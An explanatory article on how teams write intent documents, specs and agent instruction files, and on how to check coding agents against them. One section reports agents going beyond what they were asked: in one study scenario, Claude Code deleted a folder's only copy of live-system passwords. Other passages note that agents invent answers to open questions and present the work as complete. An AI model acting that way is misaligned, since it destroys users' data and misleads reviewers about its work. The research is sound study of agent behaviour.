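# Checking autonomous software agents against a written statement of intent

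## What an intent document is and how agents use it

An intent document is a written statement of what a piece of software is for, what it must do and what limits apply to the AI agents that work on it. These agents are AI models that plan and carry out software work on their own, using tools such as a file editor and a command line. A developer types a goal, and the agent splits it into tasks, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again when something fails. Agents produce changes faster than people can read them, so many teams now judge the work against the document instead of relying on reading the code. What they can learn from this check depends on how people put their wishes into the document and how the agent receives it.

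### An invented example

Toolshed is an imaginary web application through which the members of a neighbourhood tool library reserve drills and ladders. Its intent document could be as short as this:

1. Toolshed exists so that members can reserve tools without phoning a volunteer.
2. Sessions expire after 30 minutes.
3. Two members cannot reserve the same tool for the same day.
4. Only volunteers can see members' phone numbers.
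5. The reservation code is in the folder `src/bookings`.
6. Agents must not run commands on the live database.

A session in line 2 is the period for which the site treats a visitor as signed in. (People also speak of a session with an agent, meaning one continuous stretch of work with it; "working session" will do for that.)

Every line except perhaps the first is a statement in the strict sense, a sentence or clause that someone can judge met or unmet by itself. Most are rules, which say what must happen. Line 5 is a description, which says how the code is now and can be checked against it. If the folder has moved, the description is wrong, but if sessions last an hour, contrary to a rule, it is still open whether the text is wrong.

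Line 6 is about the agent's conduct, which can't be judged from the finished software. A checker (the program, model or person that decides whether a statement was met) also needs the trajectory, the step-by-step record of the agent's work, including its commands, file reads and edits. The results are usually summarised as a compliance rate, the share of applicable statements that the work meets. For example, if an agent changes only the sign-in code, lines 2 and 6 apply. If it builds the 30-minute limit correctly but tests its change on the live database, it meets line 2 and breaks line 6, so its compliance rate is 50 percent.

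### Specifications and instruction files

Teams usually split their statements between two kinds of file. A specification, or spec, describes required behaviour in enough detail to build from. For Toolshed, line 3 alone might become a page on what a member sees when a tool is taken and what happens when the previous borrower returns it late. An instruction file, typically named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is a text file that the agent software loads at the start of every session. Böckeler (2025) writes in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* that general files of this sort are relevant to all work in a codebase, while a spec is relevant only to the tasks that create or change the functionality it covers. Toolshed's lines 5 and 6 would go into its instruction file and line 3 into a spec, while line 2 could reasonably go into either.

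According to its website, the AGENTS.md format is a README for agents, and more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. The site's sample file consists of set-up commands, testing instructions and conventions for submitting changes, so much of what teams write in these files is closer to working instructions than to a statement of purpose. The files vary widely in length and structure. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares a 21-line file from a bioinformatics library with a 329-line file that has 74 sections.

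Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes how its widely used agent, Claude Code, loads these files. Each working session begins with an empty context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. The software looks for CLAUDE.md files in the current folder and every folder above it, joins them together and passes them to the model as a message. It loads files in subfolders only when the agent reads something there. Anthropic says these files are context and not enforcement, so the model may not follow a plain-text instruction such as line 6. To block an action whatever the model decides, a developer has to use a permission setting or a hook, a script that runs automatically at a fixed point.

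### Why not just tell the agent?

An instruction file reaches the model in much the same way as a chat message, but it has the advantage of remaining available after the working session ends. Intent that a developer states only in chat disappears with the session, as Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, a study based on interviews, online discussions and public repositories. Teammates cannot review that intent, and later agents cannot read it.

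When a conversation grows long, Claude Code can compact it to make room. It then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, but instructions given only in the conversation may be lost. Anthropic advises developers to move such instructions into the file.

It is also hard to check an agent's work against chat messages. Suppose a developer types "log people out after half an hour" in the morning and "an hour is fine for volunteers" after lunch. Whoever judges the result has to find both messages and work out that the second changes the first only for volunteers. A document has one current wording, and if the team keeps it under version control, each change has a date and an author.

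Developers who keep an intent document still give agents instructions in chat, and the two can conflict. Under the AGENTS.md convention, an explicit chat prompt overrides everything in the file. This is a precedence rule, which determines which source an agent follows when two conflict. As a result, the file can become outdated even when the agent follows the convention. If the file limits sessions to 30 minutes and a developer types "make sessions last an hour", the agent correctly changes the limit to an hour, but the 30-minute limit is still in the file.

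### From waterfall to spec-driven development

Writing the specification before the code is an old idea. Agarwal and colleagues follow it through five decades, from the waterfall model, in which a project finishes its requirements before starting design and code, to the current international standard for requirements engineering, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148. The difficulties are nearly as old: specifications take a lot of work to write, they go out of date as the software changes, and it is hard to tell which code satisfies which requirement. The research field that studies this last difficulty is called requirements traceability, and Gotel and Finkelstein published an influential analysis of it in 1994. The field's basic unit is the trace link, a recorded connection between a statement and the code or test that fulfils or checks it.

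Coding agents can work from ordinary prose, so a specification no longer needs a formal notation, and a developer can draft one in minutes with help from the agent that will build from it. Companies began selling this practice as spec-driven development in 2025, and Amazon released Kiro, a programming environment, that July. In *Introducing Kiro*, Swaminathan and Singh complain that a developer who steers an agent through a string of chat prompts ends up with a working application but no record of the decisions. Kiro turns a single prompt, such as a request for product reviews in a web shop, into requirements with acceptance criteria. It then generates a technical design, followed by a list of tasks that each link back to a requirement.

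Spec Kit, a free toolkit, followed in September. It has four phases (specify, plan, tasks, implement), with a human review at each. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) announced it with the slogan that intent has replaced code as "the source of truth". A third tool, Fission-AI's *OpenSpec*, is lighter. It gives each proposed change its own folder and updates the standing specs once the change is complete.

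The common label hides a large difference in how long the text is supposed to live. Böckeler distinguishes three levels:

- *Spec-first*: the team writes a spec for the task at hand and may throw it away afterwards.
- *Spec-anchored*: the team keeps the spec and goes on using it as the feature changes.
- *Spec-as-source*: people edit only the spec and never touch the code.

Böckeler found that every approach was at least spec-first, but many were vague about what should happen to the spec later. This is a problem for anyone who wants to check agents against a document over months, because a spec that is discarded after delivery can only be used to check the work at delivery.

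Some developers call spec-driven development a waterfall renaissance. Jeremy D. Miller (2026), in *What I think so far about Spec Driven Development*, rejects the comparison and treats the practice as a continuation of behaviour-driven development, an older method in which teams write examples of desired behaviour that also run as tests. The practice has spread fast. In July 2026 Agarwal and colleagues counted 470,795 spec files in 73,030 public repositories on GitHub, and 99.7 percent of the files had first appeared in 2025 or later. The count overstates serious use, since a single app generator accounts for 13,749 of the repositories and only 923 have a hundred or more stars, GitHub's rough mark of popularity. But it also leaves out Kiro, which uses different file names and was found in another 12,910 repositories.

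### Intent debt

Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, defines intent debt in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) as the absence or erosion of the explicit goals, constraints and reasons that should guide how a system evolves. The term extends the metaphor of technical debt, which is the extra work that shortcuts in the code cause later. Cognitive debt is the loss of a team's shared understanding of its own system. It concerns what people know, whereas intent debt concerns documents that are missing, incomplete or out of date.

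Storey opens with a team of students building a product with AI help. By week eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when questioned further, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions, and nobody had recorded the reasons.

A team can have a lot of intent debt without noticing a problem. Storey (2026), in *The Missing Stop Sign*, compares such a team to an Irish crossroads without a sign, where the locals all know who has right of way and things go well until a driver arrives from out of town. A young company whose founders keep every decision in their heads is in the same position. New colleagues who lacked this knowledge used to arrive rarely, but now Claude may lack it whenever it starts a new working session. Osmani (2026) argues in *The Intent Debt* that unwritten intent used to cause problems when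 someone joined or left, and now causes them in every working session, for each agent the team runs.

Osmani argues that an agent can only make a plausible guess at the reasons behind code by reading it. If the code waits 300 milliseconds before it reacts to typing, the number may come from a design decision, a benchmark, or someone who typed it once and never looked again, and the code would be the same in each case. Toolshed has this problem even with its document. Line 2 gives a number but no reason for it, so an agent told to reduce complaints about logouts has no stated reason not to raise the limit.

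Storey reports that some practitioners disagree, arguing that it hardly matters how a system reached its present state and that people can reconstruct what they need when they need it. Storey calls the matter far from settled, and the argument for intent debt rests more on examples and analogy than on measurement. The sceptics' argument is reasonable for build commands and folder layouts, which an agent can rediscover by looking, but much weaker for reasons and limits, which were never in the code. Recording intent is also not enough by itself. In a later post, Storey (2026) suggests that helping people find their way through recorded intent may matter even more than capturing it. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype for this, with guided paths that connect user needs and design decisions to code and tests.

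### What gets lost between the wish and the software

Even a team with little intent debt loses some of what people want when it writes the intent down, when it turns the text into tests, and when the agent acts.

Suppose Toolshed's volunteers chose the 30-minute limit because members use a shared computer at the library counter, and somebody once sat down and found a neighbour's account open. The volunteers want nobody to inherit another person's session, but they wrote down only a time limit. An agent can follow line 2 exactly and still leave an account open on that computer for 29 minutes. It is also unclear whether the 30 minutes start at sign-in or at the last click. Manning's *Introduction to Intent-Driven Development* has a more serious example, a password reset that changes the password as requested but leaves an intruder's existing sessions running. Intent is also lost as ideas move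 through an organisation. In a playbook for product teams, Anthropic notes that an idea changes owners several times before it reaches the engineers, and recommends that the person who had the idea write down what they want, why, and under which constraints, in their own terms.

Turning text into tests narrows it again. A test runs the software under set conditions and compares the result with an expected one. For line 2, it might sign a member in, move the clock forward 31 minutes, request a page and check that the sign-in form appears. That test would also pass if sessions expired after five minutes. Line 4 would need a test for every page on which a phone number could appear, including pages that do not exist yet, and no automated test can settle line 1. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if one agent writes the spec, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can spread to all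 three, which will still match one another.

Tests don't observe everything an agent does. Osmani describes a refactoring, a restructuring of code that should leave its behaviour alone, which changes something users depend on. The reviewer sees a tidy change and passing tests, but the tests covered only what the software had done before, not what it was for. Tests can also miss an agent's conduct, so all of Toolshed's tests can pass after an agent has broken line 6.

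A check against the document compares the tests, software or trajectory with the text and takes the text as given, so it covers only the steps after the text is written. If the volunteers meant 30 minutes of inactivity but the text says 30 minutes from sign-in, an agent that cuts members off in the middle of a reservation gets a perfect score on that line. GitHub leaves checking the text itself to the developer, who is supposed to ask at the first checkpoint whether the spec captures what they want to build, which only someone who knows what they want can answer.

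### Implementation drift and document decay

A document and the software built from it can also match at first and later diverge. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens, using the example from which Toolshed's second line is taken. Suppose a spec requires sessions to expire after 30 minutes. If the agent sets the limit to 60, that is implementation drift, in which the work departs from a document that still expresses what people want. If the agent sets it to 30, but people later decide that 60 is better and change the code without updating the spec, Agarwal and colleagues call this spec decay. Document decay is the broader term, since instruction files become outdated in the same way.

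Goal drift occurs when an agent gradually departs from the goal it was given over a long task. It may well cause implementation drift, but so may a simple misreading at the start.

A check can't distinguish drift from decay. If the limit is 30 in the text and 60 in the software, the checker reports a mismatch in either case. The practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues had built checks of this kind, including scheduled reviews by agents and tests that run with every change. These could show that code and spec disagreed, but not which of them was wrong. Settling that requires knowing whether anyone entitled to change the limit decided on 60. The document therefore needs an owner, the named person or group whose approval makes a change to it valid. If Toolshed's volunteers approved the longer limit in March, someone should correct line 2, but if nobody approved it, someone should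 correct the code.

One case can also turn into the other. Suppose an agent builds 60 by mistake and no one notices for half a year. Members get used to it, and when the volunteers find out, they decide to leave it alone. That decision makes the code right and the document out of date, although neither has changed.

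## What to write in the document

A check against the document can't cover what the document leaves out, so its author has to decide what to write about purpose, required behaviour, limits, acceptance criteria and open questions, and how much to write about the code itself. Vendors offer templates for most of this, and researchers have begun to measure what teams write and whether it improves agents' work.

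### A template and what it makes checkable

Anthropic provides a template file, intent.md, for writing down a new idea. Its worked example comes from an insurer whose customers keep calling to ask about the status of their claims.

| Part of the file | The insurer's entry | What a checker can decide from it |
| :---- | :---- | :---- |
| Problem | Customers phone to ask about their claims, and such calls take up about a third of staff call time | Nothing from the code, but after release, whether the calls have become fewer |
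| Proposed outcome | Customers see a claim's status, next step and expected date in the web portal | Whether the three items appear |
| Affected users and systems | Claims handlers, the portal team, the interface to the claims system | Whether the work touched a system missing from the list |
| Constraints | No new personal data in the portal session; existing sign-in only | Whether the change breaks either limit |
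| Open questions | Do outside loss adjusters need access too? | Whether the agent settled something that people had left open |

The problem entry is almost useless to an automatic checker but valuable to a person. Suppose the portal shows all three items on a page that customers never find. The work meets the proposed outcome, but customers keep calling, and only the problem entry gives anyone grounds to call the work a failure. The list of affected systems doesn't forbid touching anything else, so a change to an unlisted system is a reason to ask why the agent made it, but not yet a violation.

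Open questions are easy to leave out, but without them a checker can't tell a deliberate gap from an oversight. If an insurer's document lists loss adjusters' access to its portal as an open question, and the finished portal lets them in, the reviewer knows that nobody had decided to allow it.

The template has no heading for acceptance criteria, the conditions under which someone will accept the work as done. The insurer's outcome doesn't specify, for example, whether yesterday's status is recent enough. Anthropic adds this precision in the next step, when Claude turns the approved intent.md into a specification. In Anthropic's *requirements and design*, the insurer's spec has four numbered requirements: a signed-in customer sees the three items for each open claim; the status is received, in review, approved or paid; the response contains nothing else; and the information is at most 60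 seconds old. Each requirement can be checked with a yes or no. The spec also shows how the design meets each constraint, and it keeps the question about loss adjusters open, with the security team responsible for it. Loss adjusters have no portal account, and giving them one would break the limit on sign-in, so the spec leaves them out for now.

The spec has the portal keep each answer for 60 seconds, partly because the old claims system accepts only 50 requests a second. The intent.md doesn't mention how fresh the information must be, so a limit of the old system seems to have become a requirement. The insurer may find that acceptable, but the person who approves the spec should notice that the number came from the design rather than from a request.

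Implementation details, such as file names and the order of work, go into another file, separate from the statement of intent. In Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, this file is plan.md, which lists the files that will change, the risks, and the tests that will prove the result.

### Behaviour or implementation detail

Agarwal and colleagues, whose count of spec files appeared earlier, investigated whether teams keep the two apart in practice. They interviewed 21 practitioners between May and September 2026, of whom eight had built and released a tool for spec-driven development and 13 were users. They also analysed 154 Reddit posts and comments, 99 of them relevant to the practice. They selected 266 of the 85,300 repositories in which they had found specs, keeping those with a recognisable tool, an open-source licence, at least ten stars and at least ten commits (saved changes) to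 the specs. They compared the users' accounts with those of the tool makers, which they treated as the prescribed way of working.

Most tool makers keep implementation detail out of the spec, and one advised deferring it "for as long as you can", but most users put it in. The researchers had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, label 1,000 documents from their sample of files in public repositories and support every label with a verbatim quotation. Nearly all specs stated requirements, but 77.6 percent also contained implementation detail, and in 58.2 percent it filled a section or more. Among the specs with such detail, 75 percent named particular classes (named units of code), functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. OpenSpec and Spec Kit, which together produced 89 percent of the files in the sample, both explicitly tell users to leave implementation out.

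Users had decent reasons for ignoring this advice. One team specifies the *how* wherever it believes AI is weak. Another participant writes down an internal interface's error codes, which no agent could guess, so that the agent can connect to it. Agarwal and colleagues add that people often discover what they want while building it, so a clean separation of *what* from *how* may be unrealistic. The insurer's 60 seconds are a small example. Templates also play a part, since the share of specs with implementation sections varies widely between tools, and some authors may just be filling in the headings they get.

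Detailed specs cause a problem later, because developers rename classes, move files and upgrade libraries all the time without meaning to change anything for the user. If Toolshed's second line read "`SessionTimer` in `src/auth/timer.py` expires sessions after 30 minutes, using version 4 of the login library", any one of those changes could make it false, even though members still got their 30 minutes. The checker would then report a mismatch that matters to nobody, and a team that sees enough of those may well stop reading the reports. This problem is an inference. None of the participants mentioned it, and Agarwal and colleagues did not measure whether detailed specs go out of date sooner, though they very likely do.

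They advise sorting the text by how long it should last. Required behaviour stays in the lasting spec, implementation sections are marked as belonging to one change, and stable team knowledge, such as conventions and internal interfaces, goes into an instruction file. A stricter essay from the technical publisher O'Reilly recommends letting the detailed build plan start to disappear once the interfaces and tests exist, leaving only what code expresses badly, such as business reasons, safety constraints and non-goals (things the software is deliberately not meant to do). A team that keeps everything ends up with two specs, and agents will often try to follow both.

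A statement can be technical and still belong in the document. "Existing sign-in only" is about how to build the portal, but somebody at the insurer cares about it, presumably for security reasons. A workable test is whether anyone would object if a developer made a change that users wouldn't notice. The insurer's security team would object to a second sign-in system, but nobody would mind if a developer renamed `SessionTimer`.

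### What instruction files contain

Instruction files focus even more on the *how*. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected 2,303 of them from 1,925 repositories that use Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or GitHub Copilot. Two inspectors read a sample of 332 files and marked which of 16 kinds of content each contained. They agreed on 80.3 percent of the labels, and a third inspector helped settle the rest.

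| Kind of content | Share of files |
| :---- | ----: |
| Testing procedures | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, including code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process | 65.1% |
| Commands for building and running | 63.0% |
| Overview of the system | 59.0% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |
| User interface and experience | 8.7% |

Roughly six files out of seven give a checker no security statement to hold the agent to, and about as many give none on performance. An agent could make every page of Toolshed take ten seconds to load and still comply fully with most files of this kind. Some of these teams may keep such rules elsewhere, in a security policy or in automated checks, and the inspectors looked only at files in the top folder of each repository. But an agent can't take into account a policy it never loads, and anyone who checks its work against the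 file alone will miss the same rules.

Limits on the agent's own conduct seem rarer still. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites an analysis of 10,008 repositories in which Padmaraj Madatha found that fewer than 1 percent of agent configuration files declare permission boundaries. Abdo and Brom call the figure indicative. Toolshed's sixth line bars agents from the live database, which would put Toolshed in a small minority.

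### Does having a file help?

An agent can follow every instruction in its file and still solve no more tasks than it would without the file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured both how well agents followed instructions and how many tasks they solved. The study used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of real bug reports and requests from popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks built from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written instruction files. Four pairings of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, attempted the tasks with no file and with a file the agent had generated. They also attempted the 138 new tasks with the developers' file. A task counted as solved if all its tests passed.

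Compared with having no file, generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percent on SWE-bench Lite and 2 percent on the new tasks, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 percent. None of these differences was statistically significant, though developers' files did significantly better than generated ones. The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files raised it by 20 to 23 percent and developers' files by up to 19 percent, because the agents explored more, tested more and took more steps.

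The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also used tools specific to the repository more often when a file mentioned them. But overviews of the codebase did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner. This counts against Toolshed's fifth line, which gives the folder for the reservation code. The line can go out of date, and an agent would find the folder quickly without it.

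Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested whether how the information is supplied matters. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, from three Python repositories. The agents worked with no context, with the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, or with a set of wiki pages to consult when needed. Each combination of agent, task and condition ran three times, which gave 288 runs with a valid result. Claude Code passed 53.3 percent of its runs with no context, 55.6 percent with the full file and 55.6 percent with the wiki pages. The corresponding figures for Codex were 58.8, 56.9 and 52.9 percent.

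Khatri also looked at the near misses. In one, the task required the software to renew a sign-in token before it expired, but the agent wrote code to retry after the failure. In another, the agent knew the rule from the code but wired up the check incorrectly. A better instruction file would not have fixed either mistake. But in one repository, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt and 1.67 times with the wiki. An instruction file should be good for this kind of warning, although the result comes from a handful of tasks and an analysis that Khatri had not planned in advance.

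Khatri's experiment is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Khatri estimates that it had only a 57 percent chance of detecting even a 30-point difference, and detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues used far more tasks, but they gave the agents detailed, standardised task descriptions, which may have left less for a file to add. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both experiments. More importantly, both experiments measured success by testing the finished code, which doesn't show whether an agent respected limits on its conduct. The results are a good reason not to expect an instruction file to increase the number of solved tasks, but they don't justify leaving out limits, which people write down because they care about them rather than to make the agent more capable.

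The evidence for specs is weaker. Most practitioners who spoke to Agarwal and colleagues found that specs made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from improvements in the models over the same period. One team on Reddit reported that spec-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text by which vendors charge) and took about twice as long, and that it could not prove any improvement in the code. Part of the benefit may come from writing the spec. Several participants found out what they wanted, or what they had forgotten to decide, by reading the agent's draft. Agarwal and colleagues suggest testing this by having some developers give the agent their spec, others write one and withhold it, and the rest write none.

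Because specs take effort to write, most teams write them only for larger work. An estimated 82 percent of the specs in the repositories describe new features, and practitioners commonly skip them for bugs, small changes and emergency fixes. This is sensible, but it means that small changes in behaviour are the least likely to have a written statement of intent.

### Stating what the agent may touch

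There is better evidence for stating the limits of a task. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, studied agents that do more than they were asked to do. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two pieces of rubbish, two project files and an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the live system's passwords. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything.

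For 76 such scenarios the researchers wrote two versions of the prompt, identical except that one contained a block headed "Scope of consent", which stated what the user had authorised. Fixed rules, applied to the agent's recorded actions and to snapshots of the files, decided whether a run had gone out of bounds. With Claude Code as the agent, removing the block had a similar effect on all three models:

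| Model | Out-of-scope runs with the block | Without the block |
| :---- | ----: | ----: |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 scenarios by hand and treat the result as an upper bound. In their larger benchmark of 500 scenarios, where wording, distractions and other features also varied, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. The software around the model mattered more than the text. Sonnet 4.6 went out of bounds in 27.7 percent of runs in Claude Code and in 1.1 percent in OpenHands, an agent that stops to ask before it continues.

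Qu and colleagues present the paired result mainly as a warning to people who build benchmarks. If the prompt spells out the boundary, the test measures whether the agent matches its actions to the text, not whether it can work out the boundary itself. The result is encouraging for people writing an intent document, because they want the agent to follow the text. However, the block was in the prompt, next to the task, and a line in a long instruction file may have less effect. Abdo and Brom describe a workflow that is similar to the experiment in this respect, because each task comes with a list of the files that the agent may change.

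A written scope also helps the checker. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that AI checkers wrongly approved and wrongly blocked fewer actions when given the written scope, although commercial checkers still approved 8 to 26 percent of out-of-scope actions.

### Drafting the document

The procedure below combines Anthropic's drafting routine, two prompts from the O'Reilly essay, and advice on acceptance criteria from Agarwal and colleagues. Nobody has tested the combination.

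1. Describe the problem to an agent in your own words: what people can't do today, who is affected, and what better would look like. Let the agent ask about users, limits and signs of success.
2. Ask it for the smallest spec from which another agent could safely build. The draft should list assumptions, non-goals, acceptance criteria, edge cases and open questions, and mark which claims a test can settle and which need a person.
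3. Correct whatever the agent misunderstood. Write the acceptance criteria yourself, or at least approve each one. The practitioners who did this, or who reviewed the agent's tests, mostly did not name verification as a problem, though that is an association and no proof that the habit prevents defects.
4. Move every detail that nobody would miss into the plan for the current change.
5. Add the limits that authors tend to forget: security, performance, and what the agent may and may not touch.
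6. Give the draft to a different agent and ask it for contradictions, ambiguous terms, missing failures, and ways to pass every criterion while defeating the purpose.
7. When the code exists, delete the prose that merely repeats it.

How much detail to include depends on the work. The O'Reilly essay recommends a goal, a few examples, non-goals and clear acceptance criteria for a small task, and more detail for predictable work such as converting data, where tests are easy to write. For exploratory work, it recommends stating boundaries instead of outcomes. An instruction file can be even shorter. Anthropic advises keeping CLAUDE.md under a page and adding a correction after Claude makes the same mistake twice, and Gloaguen and colleagues would include only instructions that aren't already in the README.

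Suppose a Toolshed developer had written this about reservations:

> *Before:* The `BookingLock` class uses version 5 of the locking library to prevent booking problems.

A checker can confirm that the class exists and which version it uses. It can't tell what a booking problem is, and if a developer switches to another library the sentence becomes false even when reservations work perfectly. The rewrite starts from what the members want:

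> *After:*
> - **Purpose:** A member who comes to collect a reserved tool finds it there.
> - **Required behaviour:** Two members cannot reserve the same tool for the same day.
> - **Acceptance criterion:** If two members request the last free drill for Saturday at the same moment, one gets it, and the other sees that it is taken and when it is next free.
> - **Limit:** Agents must not cancel or alter existing reservations.
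> - **Open question, for the volunteers:** Can a member reserve a tool for the day the previous borrower is due to return it?

The class and the library version move to the plan for this change, along with the list of files the agent may edit. The team can discard that plan when the change is finished, and the five lines still apply.

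## Finding and settling ambiguous statements

The rewritten rule about reservations still has two readings. It bars two members from reserving "the same tool" for the same day, but the acceptance criterion below it mentions "the last free drill", which suggests the library may own several. If it owns two identical drills, most people would let two members take one each on Saturday. An agent that stores "drill" as a single tool would turn the second member away, and the rule as written allows that. The team has to find such ambiguous statements and decide what they mean, because a check based on an ambiguous statement is ambiguous too.

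### Four kinds of unclear statement

A statement is ambiguous in the strict sense if it has several distinct readings, and vague if it has one meaning but no sharp boundary. Teams also face omissions, where the document leaves out something the agent needs, and conflicts between statements that no system can satisfy together.

| Kind | Example | What settles it |
| :---- | :---- | :---- |
| Ambiguity | An order has the status "cancelled", which covers both a customer who called it off and a payment that timed out | A choice between the readings, or two words instead of one |
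| Vagueness | Search results must appear quickly | A number, or examples on both sides of the line |
| Omission | A parser must return a fallback value when it fails, but nobody has specified the value | The missing fact |
| Conflict | One requirement gives administrators a special privilege and another source denies it | A decision about which one wins |

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, use the "cancelled" example to show how resolving a small ambiguity can raise further questions. Splitting the status in two takes a few lines of code, but the team then has to decide what happens when a payment arrives after the timeout, and find out whether anyone can still tell the two kinds of cancellation apart in old records.

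The omission and the conflict are examples of the gaps that Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted in test tasks for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42 percent were missing information, 36 percent were ambiguous requests and 22 percent were contradictions. Annotators chose what to plant, so these shares don't show how common each kind is in real documents. The kinds can also be hard to tell apart. Trinh and colleagues count an instruction to handle part of a version number "appropriately" as ambiguous, because a programmer could strip that part, normalise it or pass it on, but the instruction could just as fairly be called vague.

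### Readings that nobody questions

An ambiguity does little harm if the reader notices it, because the reader can ask what was meant. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) warned about a worse case, in which customers and developers disagree about a requirement without being aware of it. This happens because each reader settles on one reading and never sees another, which Daniel Berry, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, calls subconscious disambiguation. Writers also miss readings they didn't intend. *Ambiguity in NL Requirements Documents* (Berry, 2007) gives the example "The spam filter only marks the e-mail it considers to be spam." This could mean that the filter marks spam but does nothing else to it, such as deleting it, or that it marks spam and leaves all other e-mail unmarked. Someone who already has one meaning in mind can reread the sentence many times without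 noticing the other. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) is a handbook on the linguistic sources of such ambiguities.

It is not clear that looking for ambiguous statements is worth the effort. Ribeiro and Berry (2020), in *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, write that research on methods for removing ambiguity had assumed it was. Ribeiro's earlier thesis, *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, cites studies suggesting that teams resolve most ambiguity anyway through repeated inspections and discussions, but argues that these activities may miss ambiguity that readers resolve subconsciously. In three projects, the requirements engineers had overlooked ambiguities of this kind, but their ordinary way of working had still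 been enough to prevent damage.

That is reassuring for teams of people, but it may not hold for agents. *Mind the Intent Gap* (Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi, 2026) describes how the ordinary way of working relied on developers to remember earlier discussions or ask a colleague when a ticket lacked detail. An agent either ignores the questions the text leaves open or invents answers to them, and returns a result that looks complete.

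### Eight systems from three lines

Toolshed's second, third and fourth lines each have at least two readings.

| Line | One reading | Another reading | A case that tells them apart |
| :---- | :---- | :---- | :---- |
| Sessions expire after 30 minutes | 30 minutes after the last click | 30 minutes after sign-in | A member clicks every ten minutes for an hour |
| Two members cannot reserve the same tool for the same day | The same physical drill | The same kind of tool | The library owns two identical drills |
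| Only volunteers can see members' phone numbers | Members can't see any number, even their own | Members can see their own | A member opens their own profile |

An agent can combine these readings in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and each combination is a different website. A lenient checker that accepts any reasonable reading passes all eight. If the volunteers wanted one in particular, they can't tell from a perfect compliance rate whether they got it. Each unsettled line can double the number of permitted systems, and ten lines like these would permit 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Context usually makes some combinations far more natural than others.

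A strict checker helps only if it interprets each line of the statement correctly. Suppose it accepts only one reading of each line and uses the wrong one for the line about sessions. The website the volunteers wanted then meets two of the three lines and scores 67 percent, while a website they didn't want scores 100 percent. This happens even if the checker applies its readings without mistakes, and checkers based on AI models do make mistakes in applying them.

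Tests have the same weakness unless they include a case where the readings differ. The earlier test for line 2 leaves a member idle for 31 minutes. The session should have expired by then on either reading, so both versions pass. If the member clicked every ten minutes instead, only one version would pass. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends that agents search for such cases before release, for instance by generating many inputs, and show the cases they find to the people who can decide.

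The agent that wrote the code may be a poor choice for finding ambiguous statements, since it can carry its own misreading into the tests. *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (Ullrich, Siebert et al., 2026) reports that agents relied on incorrect assumptions in several industrial projects.

### Do coding agents ask?

Researchers usually study how agents find and settle ambiguities by removing information from a complete task and giving the full version to a simulated user, a second AI model that answers the agent's questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with 500 real software issues and six models. The models generally asked no questions unless the prompt told them to. When the prompt required questions, success rates rose by up to 74 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with the full description,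 but Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54 percent. Most of the models were also bad at telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this well, with accuracies of 89 and 84 percent.

Trinh and colleagues let the agents decide whether to ask questions. Four models worked on 150 software tasks and 150 database queries, and could question a simulated colleague through a tool. On the software tasks, they asked about only 24 to 36 percent of the planted gaps, depending on the model. Only 26 to 57 percent of the questions they asked concerned a real gap.

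Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, instead told agents to clarify the request before they started building. Their 100 tasks come from real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and each client had paid at least $4,000. The two experiments gave very different results:

| Experiment | Model | Gaps, no questions | Gaps, questions possible | Full information |
| :---- | :---- | ----: | ----: | ----: |
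| Trinh and colleagues, software tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 9.4% | 69.1% |
| Trinh and colleagues, software tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | near 0% | 5.3% | 84.7% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

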